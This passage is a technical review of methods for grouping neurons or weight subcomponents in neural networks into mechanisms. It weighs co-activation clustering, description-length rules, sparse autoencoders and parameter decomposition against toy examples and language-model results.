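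*FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) used this procedure on small image and text classifiers that add and remove neurons during training and end up with roughly 50 to 65. Kazanskii ran 1,000 test examples through each trained network and used half of the examples to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the activations of every pair of neurons. The distance between two neurons was 1 − ρ, which is 0 for identical patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. Average-linkage hierarchical clustering then started with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. Kazanskii capped the final number of groups at five.

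To check the groups, Kazanskii kept their members fixed and recomputed the correlations on the other 500 examples. A network trained on pictures of clothing had three prominent groups, while one trained on more varied photographs had smaller and looser ones. This check can show that the correlations weren't an accident of the first 500 examples, but not that a group serves a single feature, because nobody has a list of the features in these datasets.

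*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) builds a similar tree, but uses the distance 1 − |ρ|, so units with opposite activation patterns count as similar. The method then works down the tree, testing which groups of units carry information about the outcome that the rest of the layer lacks. In simulations with known answers, using 32 short DNA patterns, the share of runs with a false detection stayed close to the intended 5%. When two DNA patterns nearly always occurred together, the test usually traced the information to the right pair of units, even if it couldn't tell the two units apart. But the simulated network had one unit for each DNA pattern, so these results don't show whether the method works when patterns share neurons.

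### Fifty neurons, a hundred features

The 50-neuron residual network has 100 features and appears to treat them all roughly alike, whatever its neurons compute exactly. A clustering puts each neuron in exactly one group, so 50 neurons can form at most 50 non-empty groups, and at least 50 features would not have a group of their own. Forming 50 groups would also require putting each neuron in a separate group, so no neurons would be clustered together.

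This holds for any affinity and any clustering algorithm. It would matter less if the network had learned the naive solution, because each of the 50 features it handled could then have its own group.

### What a shared neuron does to the correlations

Suppose features A and B are independent and each is active with probability p. Neuron N_A fires when A is active, N_B fires when B is active, and N_AB fires when either feature is active. For simplicity, let every activation be 0 or 1.

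N_AB is silent only when both features are inactive, so it fires on a share 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p) of inputs. N_A fires on a share p, and N_AB always fires with it. Their covariance is

p − p × p(2 − p) = p(1 − p)²

The variance of N_A is p(1 − p) and that of N_AB is p(2 − p)(1 − p)². Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives

r = √[(1 − p) / (2 − p)]

By symmetry, N_AB has the same correlation with N_B. N_AB and N_BC share only feature B, and a similar calculation shows that their correlation is (1 − p)/(2 − p).

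| p | N_A and N_AB | N_AB and N_BC | N_A and N_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |

Making features rarer reduces chance overlap between subcomponents, but it doesn't help here. About half of N_AB's activity comes from A no matter how rare A is, so the correlation rises slightly as p falls.

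Suppose five neurons, N_A, N_AB, N_B, N_BC and N_C, form a chain in which each correlates at about 0.71 with its neighbours. Single-linkage clustering, which joins two groups if any neuron in one is similar enough to any neuron in the other, can't recover the three features. A cutoff above 0.71 leaves all five neurons separate, and a cutoff below it puts them all in one cluster, even though N_A and N_C are unrelated. Longer chains of shared neurons can join any number of unrelated features.

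Average linkage, which Kazanskii used, is less prone to this chaining. Cutting the tree into three groups might put N_A with N_AB, N_B alone, and N_BC with N_C. Each group then has a main feature, but B's group lacks two of the three neurons that serve B. N_AB could just as easily have been grouped with N_B, since its correlations with N_A and N_B are equal and only sampling noise breaks the tie.

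That example favors clustering because every feature has its own neuron. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on fourth-power errors, each neuron served 10 to 12 features. If 50 neurons each serve 12 of 100 features at random, about four in five pairs of neurons share at least one feature. At p = 0.01, each shared feature adds only about 0.08 to a pair's correlation, so most neurons are weakly correlated with most others.

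Correlations between neurons in language models can also be weak. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports correlations for neurons selected because they respond to semantic roles, such as who performs an action. They averaged about 0.24 between neurons with the same role and 0.10 between neurons with different roles. The difference is in the expected direction, but the averages are so close that one pair's correlation is probably a poor guide to whether the two neurons belong together.

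### A network with no groups to find

Some networks spread their computation over all their neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on a task called Universal-AND. The input is 100 numbers, each 0 or 1, and in most experiments exactly three of them are 1. For each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, the network has to output whether both are 1. It has one layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,000, followed by a linear readout.

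The trained neurons followed a simple pattern. Each had only two different input weights, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others, and which inputs got which weight looked random. To find out whether inputs 1 and 2 are both on, the readout combines four kinds of neuron according to their weights on those two inputs. With a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU, and ignoring the other inputs, their activations are:

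| Inputs 1 and 2 | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the right answer. Other active inputs add noise, but the readout averages over many neurons of each kind.

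Every neuron therefore contributes to every output. For inputs 3 and 4, the same neurons fall into four different sets, so no single grouping works for all 4,950 pairs of inputs. Newgas didn't try to cluster the neurons. But with random weights on 100 inputs, the correlations between neurons before the ReLU should scatter around zero with a typical size of about 0.1, so any clusters an algorithm found would be due to noise.

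The counting argument can't explain this result, because Newgas found the same dense circuit with 4,950 neurons, enough for each pair to have its own. According to Newgas's approximate analysis, a dense circuit has lower error when few inputs are on, because averaging over many noisy neurons is more accurate than relying on a few cleaner ones. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights during training, also favours spreading the computation across many neurons. The hidden layer hardly needs training, since a readout trained on fixed random hidden weights followed a similar pattern.

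The circuit depends on sparsity. Once ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, the networks tended to learn cruder solutions, particularly when they had 100 neurons or fewer. Newgas also weighted the training so that the rare cases with both inputs on counted as much as the common ones, and did not test the full range of settings.

### When neurons do specialise

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks in which many neurons served one part of the data. The inputs came from 25 or 50 separate regions of the input space, and the correct output depended on a different direction, or set of three directions, in each region. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and received no information about which region an input came from.

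Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely towards one region's centre and predictive directions, with a cosine of at least 0.9. They also measured how much of its squared activation came from inputs in that region. The table shows the share of active neurons that were specialised. The figure in brackets is the approximate share of active neurons that were specialised and also got more than half of their squared activation from their own region, calculated from the published averages.

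| Activation function | 25 regions, one direction | 50 regions, one direction | 50 regions, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% (10%) | 22% (22%) | 24% (24%) |
| GELU | 78% (36%) | 75% (49%) | 71% (56%) |
| ReGLU | 44% (42%) | 75% (75%) | 95% (95%) |
| SwiGLU | 58% (41%) | 40% (27%) | 63% (36%) |

GELU is a smoothed ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two signals together, so one can switch the other off. Networks with random weights had essentially no specialised neurons, so training must have produced the specialisation. The share of specialised neurons depended heavily on the activation function, and in the ReLU networks most active neurons weren't specialised at all.

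The conditions were also favourable. There were at least 80 neurons per region, compared with half a neuron per feature in the residual network. Each input belonged to exactly one region, so two regions were never active together. Newgas's largest networks also had plenty of neurons but still learned dense circuits, which suggests that spare neurons alone aren't enough to prevent them. The two tasks differ in too many ways to say what else is needed.

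Language models also contain some small neuron groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to group neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. Their affinity score measures how much more often two neurons appear together than they would by chance, given how often each appears. After "an", one group of six neurons makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel.

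A group of neurons counted as explaining part of a prediction if removing it changed the prediction substantially, but keeping it and switching off nearly all the other neurons in the same layers did not. Groups of up to 128 neurons met both conditions for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

Shilov and colleagues point out that a partition can put a neuron shared by several mechanisms in only one of their groups. They partly avoided this by making six partitions, from coarse to fine, and pooling the results. No single partition explained more than 5.7% of prompts. Pooling may have helped as much by varying the group sizes as by letting groups overlap, but either way each partition alone missed many useful groups.

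### Letting groups overlap

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, dropped the rule of one group per neuron. They recorded the activations of one layer's neurons in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of text, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY

Each of the k columns of Z is a weighted combination of neurons, and Y gives the strength of each combination on each token. The method is called semi-nonnegative because Y can't contain negative numbers, while Z can. Combinations can therefore be added but not subtracted, which tends to make each one a recognisable part. The algorithm alternates between improving Z and improving Y, and keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z. A neuron can have a large entry in several columns.

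Shafran and colleagues tested the combinations on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model described the texts on which each combination was strongest, then wrote new sentences with and without the described concept. More than three-quarters of the combinations responded more to the sentences with the concept. The combinations did about as well as published sparse autoencoders or better, although Y may have helped by making it easier to find good texts to describe. In Llama and Gemma, Shafran and colleagues also amplified combinations while the model wrote. This steered the text towards the intended concept better than the autoencoders did, and often at least as well as a method that used labelled examples of the concept.

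The days of the week show why overlap is useful. Shafran and colleagues found that the combinations for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and that each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. A partition would have to assign the core to one day or make it a separate group, and either way most days' groups would lack the core neurons.

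Overlap removes the counting limit in principle, but it doesn't ensure that the method finds the right groups in a small network. With 50 ReLU neurons and k = 50, a Z that gives each neuron its own column reproduces the activations exactly and couldn't be sparser. The method therefore doesn't favor 100 combinations that match the features. Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 combinations per layer, far fewer than the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer, so they didn't test the case where features outnumber neurons.

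### Dividing a neuron's weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the counting limit by splitting the weights that lead into a neuron. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x_A + 3x_B). Its input weights, (2, 3), are the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 3). (2, 0) matters only when A is active, and (0, 3) only when B is. Each part can go into a different subcomponent, along with the weights that carry the same feature to other neurons. The causal importances of the two subcomponents are then uncorrelated, although the neuron's activation responds to both features.

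A matrix can therefore have more subcomponents than the number of neurons it feeds. SPD found 100 subcomponents in the 50-neuron network's input matrix, one per feature, so 100 non-empty groups are possible. A neuron that serves both features A and B can contribute to both features' groups, because the clustering sorts parts of the neuron's weights rather than the whole neuron.

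## What happens when features occur together or share machinery?

Co-activation clustering did best on networks whose features occur independently, but features of real data often occur together. The main objection to grouping by co-activation is that it can't distinguish two separate mechanisms triggered by the same inputs from one mechanism in two parts.

### Two features that share 90% of their inputs

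The idealised network again has 100 features, each active on 1% of inputs and each with two subcomponents whose causal importances are perfect. This time, feature B is active on 90% of the inputs where feature A is active, and the other 98 features are independent. Among 100,000 inputs, 900 contain both A and B, 100 contain A without B, and 100 contain B without A.

A's two subcomponents have a correlation of 1 with each other. Their correlation with B's is (0.9 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or 0.90, so correlation still ranks each subcomponent's true partner first. But spectral clustering puts A and B in the same group. The Laplacian has 99 eigenvalues of 0, 98 of 2, one of 3.6 and two of 3.8, so the largest-gap rule chooses 99 groups. Setting K = 100 doesn't help, because the next eigenvector the algorithm uses has eigenvalue 2 and splits the two subcomponents of some unrelated feature. A and B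 stay together because the eigenvector that separates them has eigenvalue 3.6 and isn't used.

A common variant, the normalised Laplacian, divides each affinity by the square root of the product of the total affinities of its two nodes. Here its eigenvalue is 1.29 for separating A from B and 2 for splitting an unrelated pair, so clustering with it finds the right groups if K is set to 100, but the gap rule still gives K = 99.

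The description-length rule of Bushnaq and colleagues joins the true partners first, which leaves 100 groups of rank 2. Write co for the share of A's inputs that also contain B. Merging A with B then changes the cost, relative to the number of inputs that contain A, by

−1.450 − 6.629co + 4α(1 − co)

At 90% overlap this is −7.4 + 0.4α, so the rule merges A and B at any α below 18.5. Other overlaps give:

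| A's inputs that contain B | Correlation | K at the largest gap | Result if K = 100 | α needed to keep A and B apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 100 | correct | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 99 | correct | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 99 | A and B merged | 3.4 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 99 | A and B merged | 18.5 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 99 | A and B merged | 200 |

(The spectral columns use the ordinary Laplacian.)

In the 90% case, any α between 19 and about 37 gives the right groups, because true partners merge up to that upper limit even if errors in their importances reduce their overlap to 90%. But a researcher would have to know that A and B were separate to see why such a high value was necessary.

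Nested features cause a similar problem. For example, a "dog" feature is active only when an "animal" feature is. If a parent feature has four equally common children and always occurs with exactly one of them, its correlation with each child is about 0.5. With 100 rank-one groups, the description-length rule merges the first child into the parent when α is below about 2.7. Almost the same condition then applies to the other three, so the parent and all four children end up in one group.

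### Are parts that always act together one mechanism?

Defenders of co-activation can reply that if a network needs two parts on exactly the same inputs, there is no reason, based on those inputs, to count them as two mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly say that the exact split in the identity layer "does not matter".

This is a good answer when the overlap is complete, but not when it is 90%. In the example, 200 inputs contain only one of the two features, and on those the network needs only two of the four subcomponents. The table shows that A and B are separate, but the clustering still groups them together because this makes the description shorter.

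A group that handles two features isn't a single-feature mechanism, even if those features always occur together. If every object has a height and a width that vary independently, a group that always handles both serves two features, much as the identity layer serves five.

A researcher can test whether a group combines separate mechanisms by changing the data. For a synthetic network, they can generate one set of inputs with feature A but not B, and another with B but not A. If the mechanisms are separate, only A's subcomponents should be important on the first set and only B's on the second.

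This test can fail if the decomposition itself used data in which A and B never separated. Suppose A and B always had equal values, and let w_A and w_B be their columns in a weight matrix. The part of the matrix that handles them is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

½(w_A + w_B)(1, 1) + ½(w_A − w_B)(1, −1)

On the original data, the second piece always reads zero, so the network needs only the first. On an input with A alone, the network needs both pieces to produce w_A, and it also needs both on an input with B alone. On the new data, the two pieces would therefore look like one mechanism, and no clustering could recover A and B from them. The researcher would have to repeat both the decomposition and the clustering on the new data.

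Another test is to remove one part at a time. SPD and VPD don't do this for the parts that matter. A subcomponent with a causal importance of 1 stays fully on, so training never shows what its partner would do without it. The pattern of damage can show how two parts are related. Suppose that removing either part alone changes one output by 1:

| How the two parts are arranged | Squared error without the first | Without the second | Without both |
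|---|---|---|---|
| They serve different outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One feeds the other, which serves one output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both add to the same output | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If the mechanisms are separate, the errors from removing them add up. In real networks they will add up less exactly, because removing A's part also changes how a shared ReLU neuron processes B. But unlike co-activation, this test can distinguish the three arrangements even if A and B always occur together.

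### Correlated triggers in Mayner's grid

Mayner varied the correlation between the groups' triggers (the conditions that make them active) in the constructed examples that confirmed that Fisher is weak when groups have similar effects on the output. When those effects pointed in the same direction, binary co-activation's ARI was 0.484 higher than Fisher's at a trigger correlation of 0 and 0.221 higher at a correlation of 0.5.

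Fisher compares effects on the output, so when those effects are aligned it has little basis for telling components apart at either correlation. Most of the 0.263 drop in co-activation's lead therefore probably comes from a lower co-activation score, as the objection predicts. But Mayner reports only the differences between the two scores, so part of the drop could come from a higher Fisher score. Even with uncorrelated triggers, the lead was 0.484, only about half of co-activation's lead on the residual networks, so either co-activation scored well short of perfect or Fisher scored well above chance.

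Aligned effects also can't show whether Fisher separates two correlated features that do different things, which was the reason for trying it. Across the whole grid, Fisher led by an average of 0.161, but the 95% interval runs from −0.026 to 0.336, so Mayner treats the difference as inconclusive. Co-activation led in the aligned cases, so Fisher must have led in others, presumably where the effects differed. Mayner also describes the grid as a check on the instruments rather than evidence about methods on trained networks.

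### When the pieces themselves mix features

Clustering can mix two features only by grouping their components together, but a sparse autoencoder can mix them earlier, by learning a single direction for both. Its training usually penalises the total activation of the latents, and using one latent for two features that occur together can lower this penalty. If features A and B have perpendicular directions of length one and both have the value 1, two separate latents reconstruct the input with a total activation of 2. One latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same input with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

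*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests this on the smallest possible case. The data has two sets of two features, like two shapes and two colours. Each input contains one feature from each set, and all four combinations are equally common. A network with two hidden dimensions stores each set as a pair of opposite directions, and the researchers then trained autoencoders on its hidden activations.

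When the two values in an input were always equal, only one of the five autoencoders trained at the main setting found any true features. The other four learned combinations, such as a particular shape in a particular colour. The researchers varied the learning rate and the sparsity penalty by a factor of 100 each, and only one setting produced a mostly correct autoencoder. Penalising similar directions didn't help, because the four combinations are at right angles to each other, just as the true features are.

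When the two values varied independently, the autoencoders learned combinations even more cleanly, which surprised the researchers. The penalty alone doesn't explain this result. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and reconstruction is perfect, combined latents have an average total activation of 0.94, compared with 1.00 for the true features. This 6% advantage is much smaller than the 29% advantage when the values are equal.

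The researchers also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More autoencoders then found true features, but many still didn't, and no setting made success reliable. For this mixture, with independent values, the average total activation is 0.77 for combinations and 0.63 for true features, so the penalty now favours true features. The remaining failures probably happened because training got stuck.

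Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found another gap between what the objective favours and what training produces. Plascencia trained autoencoders on 165 combinations of feature nesting, sparsity penalty and number of latents. In the two-feature case, the exact optimum is known to merge nested features. None of the trained autoencoders merged them, and none recovered the full set of true features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents typically had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature, and about ten times as many were active as there should have been. More than 3,000 further training runs gave the same result.

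Errors on larger benchmarks are harder to attribute to a single cause. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child can be active only with its parent and siblings are never active together, and added weaker correlations throughout. The best autoencoders reached an F1 of about 0.88, a score that combines the fraction of a latent's activations that are correct with the fraction of its feature's occurrences that it detects. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the autoencoders did.

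Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then strengthened the correlations. For most types of autoencoder, reconstruction improved while F1 fell slightly, which is consistent with the latents mixing correlated features. The effect was small, and they suspect that the tree structure and interference between the many overlapping directions hid much of it. Their autoencoders also had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, which by itself encourages mixing.

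Sparse autoencoders can fail to recover features even when the features occur independently. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders with 3,200 latents on 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but three others recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, those three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all among the most common. Failure on correlated data is therefore evidence about the effect of correlation only if the same method succeeds on independent data.

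This mixing is also difficult to check for in a language model. One standard benchmark trains a classifier on data with a false association, such as data in which all doctors are male, and measures how well removing a few latents corrects the classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested this benchmark on synthetic data with known features. When the benchmark removed many latents, autoencoders that matched the true features better tended to score worse.

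Parameter decomposition has some protection against composed features. Its subcomponents must add up to the original weights, and a rank-one subcomponent reads only one number from its input. If the values of A and B vary independently and their effects differ, one subcomponent can't reproduce both. This protection disappears when their values are tied, as in the example above of two equal features.

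### A part that serves two mechanisms

Both clustering methods put each subcomponent in exactly one group. Suppose features A and B are rare and independent. Subcomponent A1 serves A, B1 serves B, and the network needs a third subcomponent, S, for either feature. As with shared neurons, S is equally correlated with A1 and B1, so the correlations give no reason to put S in one group rather than the other.

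The description-length cost shows what this does to the clustering. Consider one input with A and one with B, and count how many group names and matrices the sender has to transmit:

| Grouping | Names | Matrices |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 and S all separate | 4 | 4 |
| A1 with S, B1 separate | 3 | 5 |
| A1, B1 and S together | 2 | 6 |
| A1 with S, B1 with a second copy of S | 2 | 4 |

Each of the first two mergers saves one name and adds one matrix, so both become worthwhile at almost the same α, which is about 8 with 100 groups. Below that value, the rule merges all three subcomponents, although A and B are independent, and above it the rule keeps all three apart. Without S, the rule would merge A1 and B1 only if α were below about 0.8, so one shared subcomponent makes the rule merge two independent features over a much wider range of α.

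The last row has the lowest value at any α, but the algorithm can't produce it because it doesn't allow copies. Copies would also count S twice, so the groups would no longer add up to the network's weights. Giving each group half of S would fix the sum, but computing either feature would require both halves. S differs from a neuron whose input weights can be divided between two features, because both features use the same weights in S.

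A researcher could instead treat S as its own mechanism, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with the output matrix of the residual network. This describes the network accurately, but the group containing S then serves two features, and the groups for A and B each lack something their feature needs.

### How many groups?

Researchers in other fields who cluster variables by correlation also have to choose the number of clusters. *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection* (Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall, 2025) tested ways of choosing it from the data. Its tests used 1,000 generated variables in 2, 50 or 100 equal-sized clusters. In the main comparison, the correlation was 0.2 within clusters and zero between them. The measured correlations were noisier when there were fewer samples.

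Neuman and colleagues keep only correlations above a threshold and treat them as links in a network. A community-detection algorithm then searches for the grouping that gives the shortest description of that network. They repeat this at many thresholds and keep the one where grouping shortens the description by the largest proportion, compared with a single group. This sets both the threshold and the number of clusters. The best threshold was stricter than the one that best balanced true and false links, because false links join separate clusters, while a cluster can lose many true links and stay connected.

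They compared two such algorithms with ordinary hierarchical clustering, cutting its tree where the spread within clusters changed most sharply. Hierarchical clustering and the stochastic block model, which describes how densely each pair of groups is linked, both found clusters even in pure noise. The block model also split large clusters and merged small ones, and with 100 clusters of ten variables it never met their standard for reliable recovery.

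The regularised map equation did better. It groups variables to shorten the description of a random walker's path, which works when the walker tends to stay within groups, and it allows for links that are missing because of limited data. It found no clusters when there were too few samples and recovered the true ones when there were enough. It can also leave a variable in a group of its own, which would suit networks where many subcomponents are already complete mechanisms. But a single-feature mechanism in the two-layer residual network has only two subcomponents, far fewer than the number of variables in any cluster in the main tests.

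Neuman and colleagues also applied the map equation to measurements of 1,934 genes in 946 brain samples. When they discarded some of the samples, its groups changed less than those of a widely used alternative. Researchers could run the same check on subcomponents without knowing the true mechanisms. This check would reveal groups that depend on noise, but it would not reveal a merger of A and B at 90% overlap, because that merger would recur in every large sample.

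A and B really are correlated, so merging them isn't a statistical mistake. In Neuman and colleagues' data, variables in different clusters had no true correlation, so more samples always made the right answer clearer. In the network with A and B, a threshold of 0.95 gives 100 groups and keeps A and B apart, while a threshold of 0.85 gives 99 and merges them, however much data there is. Both groupings describe real structure in the data.

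## What does the method find in language models?

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true mechanisms, so they have to test its clusters indirectly. They can switch off nearly everything outside a few selected clusters and see whether the model still makes the same prediction, or remove those clusters from the intact model and see which predictions fail. They can also check whether the texts on which a cluster is active have anything in common. A cluster can pass such tests without being a single-feature mechanism. For example, a cluster that contained the whole network would reproduce every prediction, and removing it would make every prediction fail.

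### Ten thousand parts in use

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed it with VPD. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. On average, 205 were causally important at each position in a text. In further runs they allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents. By a slightly different count, every run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 in use, so the number in use seems to depend on the model rather than on how many were allowed.

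The important subcomponents reproduce the model only roughly. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only those, the average prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. An optimiser that searched for harmful removals among the supposedly unneeded subcomponents did much more damage. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions moved from the original ones, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. The causal importances therefore miss some parts that matter, and any clustering based on them will miss those parts too.

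To test interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation with a large set of sparsely active units.

### Do interpretable parts still need grouping?

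Bushnaq and colleagues rarely needed clustering to understand this model's subcomponents, though they did not tune α carefully. This weakens the case for using clustering to get readable labels. It is less relevant to using clustering to find mechanisms, because a subcomponent can respond to one recognisable kind of text and still do only part of a computation.

For example, the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the subcomponents that weren't needed for this prediction, and 158 remained. Fourteen were in the attention output matrix of the third layer, and eight of those seemed to respond to angled brackets or other markup. A researcher can't tell from eight similar labels which of these subcomponents work together, or why the model has so many.

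Clustering produced two groups of subcomponents. One joins a subcomponent in the second layer with two in the third, and all three respond mainly to left angled brackets. The other has four subcomponents, which respond to left angled brackets, curly braces, opening quotation marks and the start of links. This second group could represent one broad feature, "something has opened", or several merged features, and the example texts aren't enough to tell which.

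Bushnaq and colleagues also removed two other subcomponents, one in each of the last two layers. Removing them separately lowered the probability of ">" to 0.158 and 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint drop is 3.22, almost exactly their sum. On this prompt, at least, each subcomponent seems to contribute to predicting the bracket largely independently of the other.

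### Computations spread over several positions

The description-length method compares causal importances only at the same position in a text, but transformers move information between positions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model needs information from "princess" to predict "her" after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a chain of four subcomponents. Three are important at "princess" and the fourth at "lost", where removing it changes the top prediction to "his". The fourth is never important at the same position as the other three in this sentence, so the sentence provides no evidence for clustering it with them.

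One of the three is also a mixed subcomponent, which responds to scientific text as well as to female names.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes a simpler case in a two-layer transformer trained to copy. A marker token appears twice in each sequence, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. SPD found one subcomponent in each query, key and value matrix, except for the second layer's value matrix, which had 11. The table shows where each is important:

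| Position | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| First marker | key, value | |
| Token after it | query | key, value (about 5 of the 11) |
| Final marker | | query |

Clustering by position would split this circuit into at least three groups. Pooling each subcomponent's importance over the whole sequence wouldn't help correlation either, because every sequence needs the circuit, so most of the columns would be constant.

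The same work applied SPD to GPT-2 small on two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. It found 96 active subcomponents. Two of them, one for "obe" and one for "Bryant", both carried basketball information, and the prediction fell most when the researchers suppressed both. The two support the same fact but again act at different positions. A clustering would have to measure how often the network needs both, and two sentences are too few to show that.

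Parts that are active on nearly every token are also hard to cluster correctly. In the 67-million-parameter model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, so their correlation can't exceed about 0.24, and the spectral method would barely link them. The description-length method would merge them at almost any α, but it would also merge them with every other part that is nearly always active, whatever that part does.

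### Testing 1,024 clusters

Mayner clustered the same VPD decomposition using co-activation and the two gradient-based affinities that had done best on the residual networks, K-FAC and tangent-field. Mayner chose 1,024 clusters on one set of texts, then compared the affinities on 196 others, using four random seeds. Mayner measured error as the KL divergence between the original model's next-token predictions and its predictions with only some clusters on, plotted this against the total rank of the clusters, on a logarithmic scale, and took the area under the curve. A smaller area means the clusters preserve the predictions better for their size.

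Co-activation had the smallest area, and every difference was well clear of zero:

| Affinity | Area above that of co-activation |
|---|---|
| Identity-G (control) | 0.0070 |
| K-FAC | 0.0109 |
| Fisher cosine | 0.0113 |
| Tangent-field | 0.0129 |

These differences are large compared with the average of 0.0080 for co-activation, K-FAC and tangent-field on the texts used to choose the number of clusters. If their scores were similar on the test texts, co-activation's area there must have been close to zero.

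But among the other affinities, Identity-G beat K-FAC, even though on the residual networks Identity-G was at chance and K-FAC did better. The measure therefore doesn't reliably rank affinities by how well they find mechanisms. The shuffled control didn't show how a meaningless grouping would score, because it produced no clusters that Mayner could compare at the same ranks.

Mayner also tested selected clusters on 60 prompts that needed a closing bracket or similar mark and 16 that needed a possessive pronoun. Necessity is the fall in the correct token's log-probability when the clusters are removed. Recovery is how much of the gap between everything off and everything on they restore by themselves, where 1 is all of it. Each cell gives necessity, then recovery:

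| Prompt and correct next token | Co-activation | Tangent-field | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The prose insertion is (the internal identifier", then ")" | 18.26; 0.994 | 4.67; 0.883 | 5.69; 0.916 |
| "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", then "her" | 14.24; 0.999 | 1.66; −0.002 | 1.78; 0.001 |
| "The prose insertion is [a deterministic ordering", then "]" | 9.33; 0.998 | 2.97; 0.804 | 2.21; 0.850 |

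Across all the prompts, co-activation scored 7 to 8 units higher on necessity than the alternatives. On the pronoun prompts, its recovery was 0.96 higher than tangent-field's and 0.85 higher than K-FAC's.

The necessity scores are so large that they call for caution. A fall of 18.26 divides a probability by about 85 million. The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so even a uniform guess would give ")" a far higher probability than the damaged model did. A model that had only lost track of an open bracket should not do this badly. Removing co-activation's clusters also disrupted unrelated text more than removing tangent-field's clusters did, with an off-target KL divergence 6.18 higher on the bracket prompts.

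The selected clusters probably included subcomponents that the model needs for almost everything it does. Bushnaq and colleagues found at least one such subcomponent, in the last layer's attention output matrix. It seems to set the typical size of later activations, and removing it essentially destroyed the bracket prediction. A cluster containing such subcomponents would have high necessity and high recovery, and removing it would also cause the off-target damage that Mayner measured. Checking the sizes and members of the selected clusters would show whether they include such subcomponents.

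High recovery is also weak evidence that a cluster is complete. In the "princess" example, Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that, with all others off, raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895. When an optimiser set how much of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six were enough to produce the word but were a small part of what the model used to predict it.

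The alternatives to co-activation caused less off-target damage but did worse on necessity and recovery. Under Mayner's rules, those losses outweighed the gain, so the recommendation was to keep co-activation. That is reasonable if the aim is to compress the model into clusters. Off-target damage deserves more weight when the aim is to find single-feature mechanisms, because removing a mechanism that serves one feature should not affect how the model handles other text.

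A planned interaction test might have helped, presumably by showing whether parts in the same cluster depend on one another, but it produced no result. It required 256 exactly matched pairs for each comparison, and the co-activation clusters had none.

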